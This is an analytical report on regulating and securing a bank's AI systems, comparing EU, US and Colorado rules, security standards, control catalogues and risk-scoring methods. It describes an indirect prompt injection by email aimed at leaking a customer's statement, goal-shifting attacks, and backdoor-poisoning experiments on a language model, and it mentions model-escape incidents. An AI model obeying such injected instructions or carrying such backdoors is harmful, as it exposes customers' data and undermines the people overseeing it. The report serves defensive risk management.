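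The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This looks more promising because Article 55 expressly mentions risks from a model's development. A company that sells a model may therefore have to show that it took those risks seriously beforehand. The argument is weaker for a model that never reaches the market, even though its escape could do just as much damage.

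A company could also object to being penalized for conduct that occurred before the Commission could impose fines. The duties have applied since August 2025, but OpenAI disclosed its incident before the Commission had that power. The Commission can avoid this problem by investigating how the companies currently contain their models.

### US guidance on model risk

US banks have managed the risks of statistical models for decades. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. They told banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have people who hadn't built them check the reasoning behind them, compare predictions with outcomes, and watch for deterioration.

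On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) contains the same guidance and says that it is not enforceable and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

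Under the guidance, how deeply a bank checks a model depends on the model's complexity and importance. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need may use it sooner if other controls are in place. *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* says that the agencies "required" banks to validate models bought from vendors, but "required" is too strong because a bank can depart from the guidance without criticism.

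Bulletin 2026-13 applies to the bank's credit model but not to the assistant, because it excludes generative and agentic systems. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, agrees that the old framework fitted language models badly but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test and monitor such systems. It also notes that Congress's audit office found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, whatever the agencies called it. Banks therefore have some reason to doubt that new guidance will stay optional in practice.

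### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC filled part of this gap with *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that the document is for examiners and sets no expectations for banks. The OCC says that it prepared the text with the help of SI and that a human reviewed and approved it.

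The framework has sixteen components in six pillars, with two of the components under more than one pillar.

| Pillar | What an examiner looks for | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if it goes wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents harmful actions | Human review and monitoring; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
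| Oversight | Who watches the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human review and monitoring; performance monitoring; reporting |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Testing; documentation; third-party risk; internal audit |

Examiners can sort systems into tiers by the consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", which is how far the bank lets a system decide and act on its own. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

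Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors that a bank may consider. Most of them distinguish between the bank's two systems.

| Factor | Credit model | Customer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | Someone loses a loan, or gets one they can't repay | A stranger receives private records |
| Reversibility | Partial: the bank can reconsider, but the house may be gone | Very low once an email has left |
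| Autonomy | Low if staff make the decision, high if the cutoff decides | High, except where staff approve an action |
| Permissions | Returns a score | Reads records and sends email |
| Explainability | High: a dozen weights | Low: billions of weights |
| Provenance | The bank's own records | Another company's model |

The assistant belongs in a high tier in its original form, with access to every customer's records and no human approval. The bank's limit on records and its approval rule for emails would justify a lower tier, because they would reduce both the consequences and the transfer of agency. The credit model's tier depends mostly on the bank's procedures. If a loan officer considers each application and uses the score as one piece of evidence, the model has little agency. If the software refuses everyone above the cutoff, the model belongs in a high tier, even though it has only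 a dozen weights.

The EU's strictest duties therefore apply to the credit model, whether or not a person makes the final decision, and few of them apply to the assistant. The OCC's framework mainly covers the assistant, and most of the credit model's risks fall under Bulletin 2026-13 instead.

Under the framework, examiners should also not treat SI as a separate risk category. A wrongful refusal belongs under compliance or credit risk, and a leaked statement under operational risk. The bank already has staff and limits for these categories, so the work stays with people who understand lending and fraud. But a flaw in the assistant's original model could appear as small entries in several categories that no one adds up, and the OCC does not require banks to do so.

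Examiners now have less power to press a bank on such matters. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the two agencies finalised standards directing examiners towards material financial risks. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, the agencies wanted less attention to process and documentation, though these make up much of risk management. A $3 million theft through the assistant would be 0.01% of the assets of a $30 billion bank, so an examiner might struggle to call the weakness material before anyone exploited it.

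The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal. However, the OCC told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact, the form that bias in a credit model is most likely to take. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

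### Colorado's law and the legal weight of NIST's framework

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law, since repealed and replaced, covered high-risk systems, including those used in lending, and required both developers and the companies that used their systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a company using such a system could demonstrate reasonable care with a risk-management programme consistent with NIST's voluntary framework. Following the framework would have helped companies defend themselves against the state.

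That law never took effect. After critics argued that its duties would stifle innovation, the legislature replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1. LawFuel reports that the governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

The replacement for Colorado's AI Act covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about people, including financial ones. It drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the compulsory risk-management programmes. DLA Piper (2026) says the state's existing anti-discrimination laws apply to automated decisions instead. Companies must also inform people and keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado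 Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). If each missing notice counted as a violation, 500 missing notices could cost a bank up to $10 million.

The bank may be able to avoid some of these duties. Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026) advises lenders subject to federal credit laws to check whether their existing compliance programmes qualify them for a safe harbour.

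The privacy group EPIC objected, in *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law*, that the bill removed important safety and testing requirements. Those requirements mattered because an anti-discrimination law helps only when someone can detect discrimination. A refused applicant sees only their own refusal and can't tell that the model refuses reliable people in their group four times as often as others. The old law would have made the bank look for such a pattern. But its link to NIST's framework was a weakness, because a bank that set itself generous limits and kept tidy records might have had a good defence.

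Other states still impose duties. Nixon Peabody mentions California's rules on automated decisions, Illinois's rules on AI in employment and Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act. NIST's work still has some legal weight under the Texas law, though it lost that weight in Colorado. The Texas law protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

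### What each regime can enforce

| Rules | Legal force | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Binding from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | National authorities; usually the financial supervisor for banks | Order corrections or withdrawal; fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Binding; fines since 2 August 2026 | European Commission | Demand information, evaluate or restrict a model; fine up to the same limits |
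| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | European Commission, through the Act | Consider a signatory's commitments when setting a fine |
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Guidance | US bank regulators | Nothing for departing from the guidance alone |
| OCC examiner framework | Advice to examiners | OCC | Ask questions; act only under other laws |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Binding from 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | Seek up to $20,000 per violation |

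Suppose the bank launches a new credit model in 2028 without testing how it treats recent immigrants. In the EU, skipping the test could itself be a breach, even if the model is fair. A US regulator would usually need evidence of unlawful discrimination or of a serious danger to the bank to act, and that evidence may not exist without the test.

The EU approach has drawbacks too. A bank with a fair model can still face a penalty for poor records, and a small lender has to pay for the same kinds of documents as a large one. Its advantage also depends on inspection, because the bank assesses its own credit model and a weak Article 9 file could go unread until a customer complains or a supervisor asks for it.

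## International standards and industry control catalogues

A bank can pay an outside auditor to inspect its work and issue a certificate, even though a supervisor may never read the bank's risk file. What the certificate proves depends on the kind of document the auditor uses. A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation makes decisions, keeps records and reviews results, while a control catalogue lists protective measures. For the bank's customer assistant, a management-system standard would require a procedure for deciding which emails need an employee's approval, and evidence that staff follow it. A control catalogue would list the approval itself.

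### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023, is a management-system standard for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, their standard for information security, so a bank certified under that standard can extend its existing audits and reviews. The requirements are in seven clauses:

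- **Context (clause 4):** decide which activities and systems the management system covers.
- **Leadership (5):** adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- **Planning (6):** set methods for assessing and treating risks, and for assessing how AI systems affect people and society.
- **Support (7):** provide resources, competent staff and documentation.
- **Operation (8):** carry out the planned assessments and treatments.
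- **Performance evaluation (9):** monitor results, run internal audits and have senior managers review the system.
- **Improvement (10):** correct failures and deal with their causes.

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, suppliers and the life cycle of AI systems. An organization may leave some out, but it must justify each inclusion and exclusion in a statement of applicability.

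An independent certification body, not ISO, certifies the bank. Its auditors first read the bank's documents, then visit to check that staff follow them. For the assistant, an auditor might find the email approval rule in the risk assessment, request a week of approval records, and ask an employee what they do when a request looks wrong. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

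Suppose the bank's procedure requires a prompt-injection test before every release. If staff skipped one test, the auditor would record a nonconformity, and the bank would have to correct it. If they ran the test and 8% of injections succeeded, but the responsible manager accepted that rate under the bank's own criteria, the auditor would probably have nothing to record. The certificate is evidence that the bank has a working process for finding risks and deciding what to do about them, but not that the assistant is secure.

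A customer should also check the certificate's scope, because the bank could include the assistant and leave out the credit model. Even within that scope, auditors look only at samples. If the bank had 40 AI systems, four of them without a risk assessment, an auditor who picked six at random would have a 51% chance of missing all four.

### Risk guidance in ISO/IEC 23894

An organisation certified under ISO/IEC 42001 needs a method for assessing risk, and ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, provides one. It adapts ISO 31000, a general guide that organisations use for risks as different as currency movements and factory fires. Both use the same steps: set the scope and criteria, identify risks, analyse their likelihood and severity, compare them with the criteria, and treat the risks that exceed the criteria. Consultation, monitoring and record-keeping continue throughout.

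ISO/IEC 23894 adds advice about AI at each step. Its annexes list objectives that AI might affect, such as fairness and privacy, and sources of risk, such as poor data, lack of transparency and the level of automation. They also match the steps to stages in an AI system's life cycle. The automation entry would prompt the bank to ask what its assistant can send without approval, and the data entry would prompt it to consider the missing repayment records of applicants it refused.

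The document contains only recommendations, so organisations cannot be certified against it. Its content overlaps heavily with NIST's framework, and the main reason to choose it is that an organisation already uses ISO 31000 for its other risks.

### Five industry and technical documents

ETSI, one of the EU's three official standards organisations, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) in 2025. The standard assigns most of its provisions to particular roles. The bank is a developer because it fine-tuned the assistant's model, and a system operator because it runs the assistant. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall", which marks a requirement, and the other 23 use only "should". For example, the standard requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs.

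The standard focuses on systems with deep neural networks, so it suits the assistant better than it suits the credit formula. It is also free, while ISO charges for its standards. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), the Estonian standards body's entry for the standard, lists no EU directive or regulation, which suggests that following the standard brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

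Google's *Why SAIF?* describes the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), first released in 2023, as a public version of the company's internal security framework. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) explains that SAIF maps risks to four parts of a system: data, infrastructure, model and application. Further controls cover testing and governance. For each control, Google specifies whether the model's creator, the company using the model or both can implement it. SAIF 2.0 added guidance on agents.

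The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit, built its AI Controls Matrix by extending a catalogue for cloud computing. Much of the matrix therefore covers ordinary security, such as data centres and encryption. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) lists 13 controls in the domain for protecting models. The matrix comes with audit guidelines and a 320-item questionnaire. A company can publish its own answers in the CSA's registry or go on to an outside audit and certification, so certification is not limited to management-system standards.

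Cisco's framework is mainly a catalogue of threats. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, sort attacks by objective, technique and subtechnique, and include 25 kinds of harmful content, from malware to unauthorised medical advice. They plan to match the objectives to controls, but the first release does so only partly. The bank could use the framework to design tests but would need another document to choose defences.

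The Agent Control Standard is a technical specification for stopping an agent while it runs. At certain points, called hooks, the agent's software sends a description of the agent's next step to a separate program, the guardian agent. The guardian can allow, deny or modify the step, ask for a decision, or defer. The standard became public in May 2026, and OWASP announced on 2 September that the standard's developers had donated it to OWASP's generative AI project.

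| Document | Scope | Size | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI in any organisation | 7 clauses of requirements, 38 annex controls | 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on AI risk | No requirements | 2023 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security of AI models and systems | 13 principles, 72 provisions | 2.1.1, December 2025 |
| Google SAIF | Security of AI systems, including agents | 15 risks, 24 controls | 2.0 |
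| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Security of AI and cloud systems | 247 control objectives in 18 domains | 1.1, June 2026 |
| Cisco framework | Attacks on AI and harmful content | 19 objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques | First release, December 2025 |
| OWASP Agent Control Standard | Control of running agents | 16 hooks, 5 verdicts, a mandatory core and 6 optional profiles | 0.1.0, May 2026 |

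### One prompt injection in two catalogues

Suppose a stranger sends the bank an email containing hidden instructions for the assistant to send them another customer's statement. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists this technique as AML.T0051.001. MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defences has an entry for it, *Indirect*, but the entry doesn't yet link the technique to the information that D3FEND uses to suggest countermeasures, so the bank has to look for controls elsewhere.

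ETSI's standard mentions indirect prompt injection only in its introduction, so the bank has to work out which provisions apply. SAIF lists prompt injection as a risk and links it to controls. The table shows how each one covers the attack.

| Stage | ETSI EN 304 223 | Google SAIF |
|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the model | Check and sanitise data and inputs | Input Validation and Sanitization |
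| The model processes the hidden text | Design the system to withstand attacks; test it before release | Adversarial Training and Testing |
| The model requests the statement and an outgoing email | Grant only the permissions the system needs, and assess their risks | Output Validation and Sanitization; Agent Permissions |
| An employee could stop the email | If human oversight is a control, build and maintain technical measures that support it | Agent User Control |
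| The bank investigates | Log system and user actions | Agent Observability |

SAIF is more specific about the model. It includes training on adversarial inputs, and Google also advises separating an agent's instructions from other input, often with special control tokens. But SAIF lists the controls on permissions and user approval in its application group, so a bank that read only the model group would miss the measures that limit the damage.

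ETSI's standard requires developers who can't resolve a threat to tell the system's operators, who must then tell its users. Prompt injection is such a threat, so the bank would have to warn the people who use its assistant. If the publisher of the original model followed the standard, it would have to warn the bank.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published more concrete advice, which it aligned with the specification that preceded ETSI's standard. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing. A stranger has no right to account records, so the assistant should have no access to them while it handles the stranger's email. This is stricter than ETSI's rule on permissions. The bank could arguably follow that rule and still give the assistant constant access to account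 records, because it needs them to do its job. David C also suggests watching for failed tool requests, since attackers usually have to refine an injection over several attempts.

Neither ETSI nor SAIF sets a maximum success rate for injections, and both leave it to the bank to build the checks. The Agent Control Standard could help the bank build them. When the model requests the outgoing email, the guardian could return "ask", and an employee would decide whether to send it. The bank would still have to write the rule that triggers "ask".

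The standard's mandatory core would also leave gaps. It doesn't require the software to report to the guardian that the recipient's address came from a stranger's message. An optional profile adds the origin of each piece of information, which designs like CaMeL need. The hooks for stored memories and retrieved documents are only recommended, so an instruction in either could reach the model before the guardian checked it. The core log records the sequence of steps but need not include a fingerprint of each request's content, so the bank would want the optional audit profile if it had to prove which statement the assistant tried to send.

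### What the authors know and what they sell

Security companies may see attacks years before standards committees hear about them. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, contributed techniques to ATLAS, along with a case study about Microsoft 365 Copilot. In the case study, an outside attacker with no access to any company account makes Copilot give a fraudulent answer when an employee asks for a supplier's bank details. A bank could test its own assistant for the same weakness.

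Two people from Zenity also coordinate the Agent Control Standard, according to TechIntelPro's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance*. Another founding contributor, Pillar Security, sells controls for running agents. Its blog post on the standard, *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026), invites readers to request a product demonstration. Because the standard puts a separate guardian beside every agent, it creates demand for guardians. But a common interface would also make it easier for the bank to switch guardian suppliers, so the vendors' interests and the bank's partly coincide.

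Google describes the SAIF controls as independent of any technology, but Curry and Beanish match each one to Google products. For the control against poisoned training data, which is sound, they suggest automated checks for unusual shifts in a dataset because poisoning "often appears as statistical anomalies". This recommendation is weak because poisoned data can be a tiny share of the training data, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, and a check for shifts in the whole dataset would probably miss it.

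Chang and colleagues compare Cisco's framework with MITRE's, NIST's, OWASP's and the guidelines of AI companies on seven points. They give their own framework "Yes" on all seven, and the other four a combined three out of a possible 28. One of the points is "unified integration", which is what Cisco set out to provide. None of the points covers whether a framework prescribes controls. Chang and colleagues criticise MITRE's ATLAS for not prescribing them, but their own framework doesn't either. Their inventory of attacks is still useful. Cisco admits elsewhere that defences inside a model can make attacks harder but can't eliminate them.

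Independent bodies have interests too. Companies pay the certification bodies that audit them, so a strict auditor could lose clients to a lenient one. Accreditation bodies supervise auditors to limit this, and in 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for those who audit AI management systems. ETSI has more than 900 member organisations, which makes it hard for one vendor to shape a standard around its products. The large membership may also be one reason ETSI's provisions are so general.

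### What mappings save and what they hide

A mapping lists which parts of one framework correspond to which parts of another, so that an organisation can reuse its evidence. The CSA has compared its 247 control objectives with several other frameworks. "No gap" means that the other framework fully covers a CSA control, and "full gap" means that it doesn't cover it at all. Bregkou gives these results:

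| Compared with | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | CSA's rating of the alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, a German government catalogue for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
| AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
| NIST AI RMF and AI 600-1 | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

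Suppose the bank already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and wants to adopt the CSA's matrix. If it needs four hours to document a new control, two for a partly covered one and half an hour for a fully covered one, the mapping cuts the work from 988 hours to about 287.

That estimate is probably too optimistic. ISO/IEC 42001 has far fewer controls than the matrix, so it can fully cover 145 of the matrix's controls only if general requirements count as covering many specific measures. The bank's certificate might show that it has a process for deciding who gets access to a model, but the CSA's control requires a particular restriction, which an auditor would still want to see.

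Coverage also depends on the direction of the mapping. If a catalogue of 100 controls includes all 10 controls from a smaller one, it covers 100% of the smaller catalogue, but the smaller one covers only 10% of it. Bregkou's figures measure how much of the CSA's matrix each framework covers. They don't measure how much of ISO/IEC 42001 a bank would meet by adopting the matrix, although Bregkou cites them when recommending the matrix as a bridge to certification.

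The ratings involve further judgement. AIUC-1 gets a higher rating than the EU AI Act despite having a larger share of full gaps. Bregkou explains that 97 of AIUC-1's 104 full gaps concern ordinary security, which it deliberately leaves to other standards. But Bregkou says much the same about NIST's documents, which get the lowest rating.

Matches can also represent very different amounts of work. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* matches one control in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, on managing user accounts, to 11 controls in the CSA's matrix. A bank that had met only one of the 11 might mark the NIST control as done. The mapping also uses an older version of the matrix, with 243 controls.

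Standards can define the same term differently. ETSI defines risk assessment as identifying, analysing and mitigating threats, whereas ISO treats mitigation as a later step called risk treatment. A bank that submitted its ISO risk assessment as evidence for ETSI's could therefore list every threat without showing that anyone had dealt with them. ISO 31000 also defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad, while security catalogues use the word only for harm.

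Even codes and abbreviations can be ambiguous, so staff could consult the wrong text if a spreadsheet records nothing else. In the body of Cisco's report, AITech-1.3 means prompt injection that involves several agents, but in the appendix it means goal manipulation. ACS can refer to Microsoft's Agent Control Specification or to OWASP's standard.

Errors can also build up when mappings are chained. If each mapping were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, a chain of three would be right 73% of the time. The bank can avoid much of this by linking its evidence directly to each framework's text and noting the version. For the rule on outgoing emails, it would keep one file with the rule, the approval records and the latest injection test, and separately compare that file with ETSI's, Google's and the CSA's text.

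## Scoring risks and testing whether the frameworks work

A bank with a complete file of evidence still has to decide which risk to deal with first. Organisations usually decide by scoring each risk, and the order can depend on the scoring method.

The simplest method is a grid, in which staff rate the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. This takes an afternoon and little data, but the ratings are ordinal, meaning they show the order of risks and not the distance between them. Suppose a likelihood of 2 stands for a 1–10% chance a year, a likelihood of 3 for 10–50%, and an impact of 3 for a loss of $100,000 to $1 million. A data leak with a 9% chance of costing $900,000 scores 2 × 3 = 6, while an outage with an 11% chance of costing $110,000 scores 3 × 3 = 9. The outage ranks higher, although its expected loss is $12,100 and the leak's is $81,000.

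### A severity score for agents

Security teams often use a finer scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It rates a software flaw from 0 to 10 according to how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage would follow. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) raises that score when the flaw is in an agent. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version on 19 March. Its formulas are:

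uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F/10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten ratings of the agent, each 0, 0.5 or 1. They cover its autonomy, tools, control through ordinary language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, links to other agents and ability to modify itself. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 if mitigations are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong.

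Suppose the bank's customer assistant has an injection flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0, and its ten ratings add up to 6. The uplift is 4 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 2.3, so the score is 8.3, or "high". The bank's limit on records and its approval rule for emails lower F to 5 and, if the bank can show that they work, M to 0.67. The new score is then 5.3, or "medium". The same controls lower the score twice, once through F as reduced autonomy and access, and once through M as mitigation.

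In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal until the assistant gives inaccurate answers. The attack scores 2.1 on CVSS but 7.1 on AIVSS. OWASP sensibly concludes that the owner should restrict the assistant's memory and autonomy before addressing the technical flaw.

The scores are less useful for setting priorities because the uplift pushes most of them towards the top of the scale. CVSS rates three of OWASP's ten examples as critical, while AIVSS rates seven as critical and the other three as high. Strong mitigations multiply a score by 0.67, which lowers even the maximum of 10 to 6.7, so no flaw with strong mitigations can rank above "medium". OWASP describes the multiplier as a provisional figure that the designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report results.

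OWASP also warns that the scores are ordinal, so users shouldn't average them and should compare them only by severity band. Scores of 9.4 and 9.7 count as equal because both are critical, while 6.8 and 7.2 count as different because one is medium and the other is high. Only T concerns how likely an attack is, so AIVSS mostly measures severity, and the bank can't use it to work out whether a control is worth its cost.

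### Expected loss with ranges

The bank needs to estimate a risk in money to compare it with the cost of a control. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a widely used method, multiplies how often a loss occurs by how large it is. The bank did the same calculation to estimate an expected loss of $120,000 a year from a theft of account records. Both figures it multiplied were guesses, so ranges would be more honest than single numbers.

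Suppose staff consider three values for each figure equally likely, as in the table. They compare the theft with a more routine problem, in which the assistant quotes the wrong fee and the bank has to refund the difference. The bank has good records of these errors.

| | Theft, before controls | Theft, after controls | Wrong fee quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency per year | 0.5%, 4% or 20% chance | 0.1%, 1% or 5% chance | 3,500 to 4,500 errors |
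| Cost of each event | $1 million, $3 million or $6 million | $50,000, $200,000 or $600,000 | $30 to $40 |
| Middle frequency × middle cost | $120,000 | $2,000 | $140,000 |
| Average over the whole range | $272,000 | $5,800 | $140,000 |

With the middle values, wrong fee quotes are the larger risk. With the full ranges, the theft risk is almost twice the fee-quote risk, because a 20% chance of theft raises the average much more than a 0.5% chance lowers it. After the controls, fee quotes rank first again, and they stay first even with the worst combination for theft, which gives 5% × $600,000 = $30,000, far below the cost of the fee errors.

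The ranges also change whether the controls are worth their cost. Employees spend about ten hours a day approving emails, which costs $146,000 a year at $40 an hour. The controls save only $118,000 by the middle values, but about $266,000 over the whole range. If the bank could rule out the 20% figure, the average loss before controls would fall to $75,000, and the controls would again cost more than they save. A few weeks of testing how easily injections succeed would therefore be worth the cost.

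An average still doesn't show how large losses could be in a bad year. Some organisations set aside enough money to cover losses in 95% of years. Before the controls, the bank would need $3 million for thefts. Afterwards it would need nothing, because only about 2% of years would have a theft. The bank could still lose $600,000, so a reserve of zero wouldn't mean it was safe.

### Two newer methods and their tests

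Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, tried to replace some of the guesswork with published results. Their method scores attacks such as evasion, poisoning and model extraction:

1. Someone who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about one type of attacker, such as a customer. Most answers are ratings from 0 to 1, for example of how easily the attacker could alter inputs and how serious a wrong output would be.
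2. For each attack, the software multiplies the ratings of all the conditions that the attack needs. It takes the logarithm and rescales the results to run from 0 to 1.
3. It multiplies this feasibility by the attack's success rate in research on similar systems.
4. It combines the digital and physical versions of the attack. If they have likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.2, the result is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6.
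5. It multiplies the result by the impact and by 10.

A language model extracted the success rates from research papers. The researchers checked 50 of its records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8.

According to the text, impact should rise with severity, but the printed formula makes it fall. The formula multiplies together 1 minus the severity of each harm, so harms rated 0.6 and 0.5 give an impact of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and worse harms give a lower one. Subtracting the product from 1 would fix this, but the paper doesn't make clear which formula the software uses. The rescaling in step 2 also seems to give the easiest attack a feasibility of 1 even on a well-protected system. If so, the bank couldn't use the scores to compare its assistant with its credit model.

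Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six working systems, including a malware filter for email and a model that ranks product reviews. For each system, the developers who had filled in the questionnaire said whether they agreed with FRAME's top five attacks. Three specialists then discussed the results and gave the method an average rating of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy.

These ratings are weak evidence because everyone had seen FRAME's ranking before judging it. Agreement would have been stronger evidence if the specialists had ranked the attacks themselves before seeing FRAME's ranking. Comparing the scores with later attacks on the six systems would have provided even stronger evidence.

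FRAME can also rescore a system after the owner adds a defence. For the review-ranking model, adversarial training cut the score of the top attack from 5.984 to 1.795, because the attack succeeded only 30% of the time against models trained this way. But the original score already included a success rate, and FRAME multiplies that score by the new rate instead of replacing the old rate. If an attack succeeded 30% of the time both with and without the defence, its score would still fall by 70%.

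*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) focuses on estimating financial losses. It sorts 53 threats into nine groups, including misuse, bias, unreliable outputs and drift, and links each group to types of loss such as fines and damaged reputation. An organisation then estimates a range for how often each threat will cause a loss and a range for how much that loss will cost. Monte Carlo simulation draws random values from these ranges thousands of times to estimate how likely losses of different sizes are.

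Huwyler tested only whether incidents could be sorted into the nine groups. All 133 incidents reported to a public database between May and November 2025 fitted into one of them. Misuse accounted for 81, unreliable outputs for 36, supply-chain problems for 7 and the other six groups for 9. These counts are inconsistent with the paper's methods section, where Huwyler names unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures. The perfect fit shows only that the groups are broad enough. Huwyler didn't compare any predicted loss with an actual one, so the test gives no reason to trust the amounts that a bank would calculate.

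### When one defence affects another risk

FRAME leaves the scores for privacy attacks unchanged when it adds adversarial training, but experiments suggest that this is too simple. Song, Shokri and Mittal found in 2019 that adversarial training could make membership inference's advantage over guessing up to 4.5 times as large. The training fits the model closely to each example and to inputs near it, which can make the examples easier to recognise afterwards. Benz and colleagues found in 2021 that adversarial training could also widen the gaps in accuracy between image classes. Those classes were types of object, so the finding is only indirect evidence about unfairness to groups of people.

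In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) built a software library for measuring such side effects. They trained models with and without a defence, then attacked them in a way the defence wasn't designed to stop.

| Defence | Other risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Inferring a person's race or sex from the model's outputs | About 2 points more accurate on census records; inconsistent on photographs |
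| Adversarial training | Model extraction | On census records, copies agreed with the original 95.3% of the time after the weakest training and 98.3% after the strongest |
| Removing outliers from the training data | Model extraction | On census records, agreement stayed at about 99%, while the original's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 77.6% |
| Differentially private training | Backdoors in a language model | Strong protection against 67 poisoned examples, almost none against 3,367 |

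Waheed and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may make models easier to copy, but their results on a census dataset give little evidence of this. In their outlier experiment, copies of an undefended model agreed with the original 99.1% of the time, a higher rate than for any adversarially trained census model in a separate experiment. The researchers may have trained the models differently in the two experiments, so this isn't a clean comparison.

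The backdoor result is clearer. The researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model to judge whether film reviews were positive, and poisoned some of the 67,349 training examples. With 67 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 98.9% of the time. Differentially private training with ε = 1 cut this to 2.0%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 95.9% to 90.1%. With 3,367 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 98.6% of the time even with the same private training. The protection applies to single records, so it can suppress the effect of a small group but not of thousands that share the trigger. Testing only one of these amounts would have greatly overstated or understated how well the defence works.

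Real systems need several defences at once. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 35 published defences and found that 11 had no public code and several others failed to run or didn't suit image data. It then combined 11 working defences in more than 700 ways on a small image classifier, and counted a change of more than 2% in a performance measure as interference.

Earlier studies had examined 15 of the pairs. Sharma and colleagues found conflicts in eight of these, and their results for three pairs contradicted at least one earlier study. The studies may have disagreed because they used different versions of the same type of defence. The stage at which a defence acts also mattered. Adversarial training conflicted with a tool that removes backdoors after training, but when it was combined with a tool that removes outliers before training, both defences improved.

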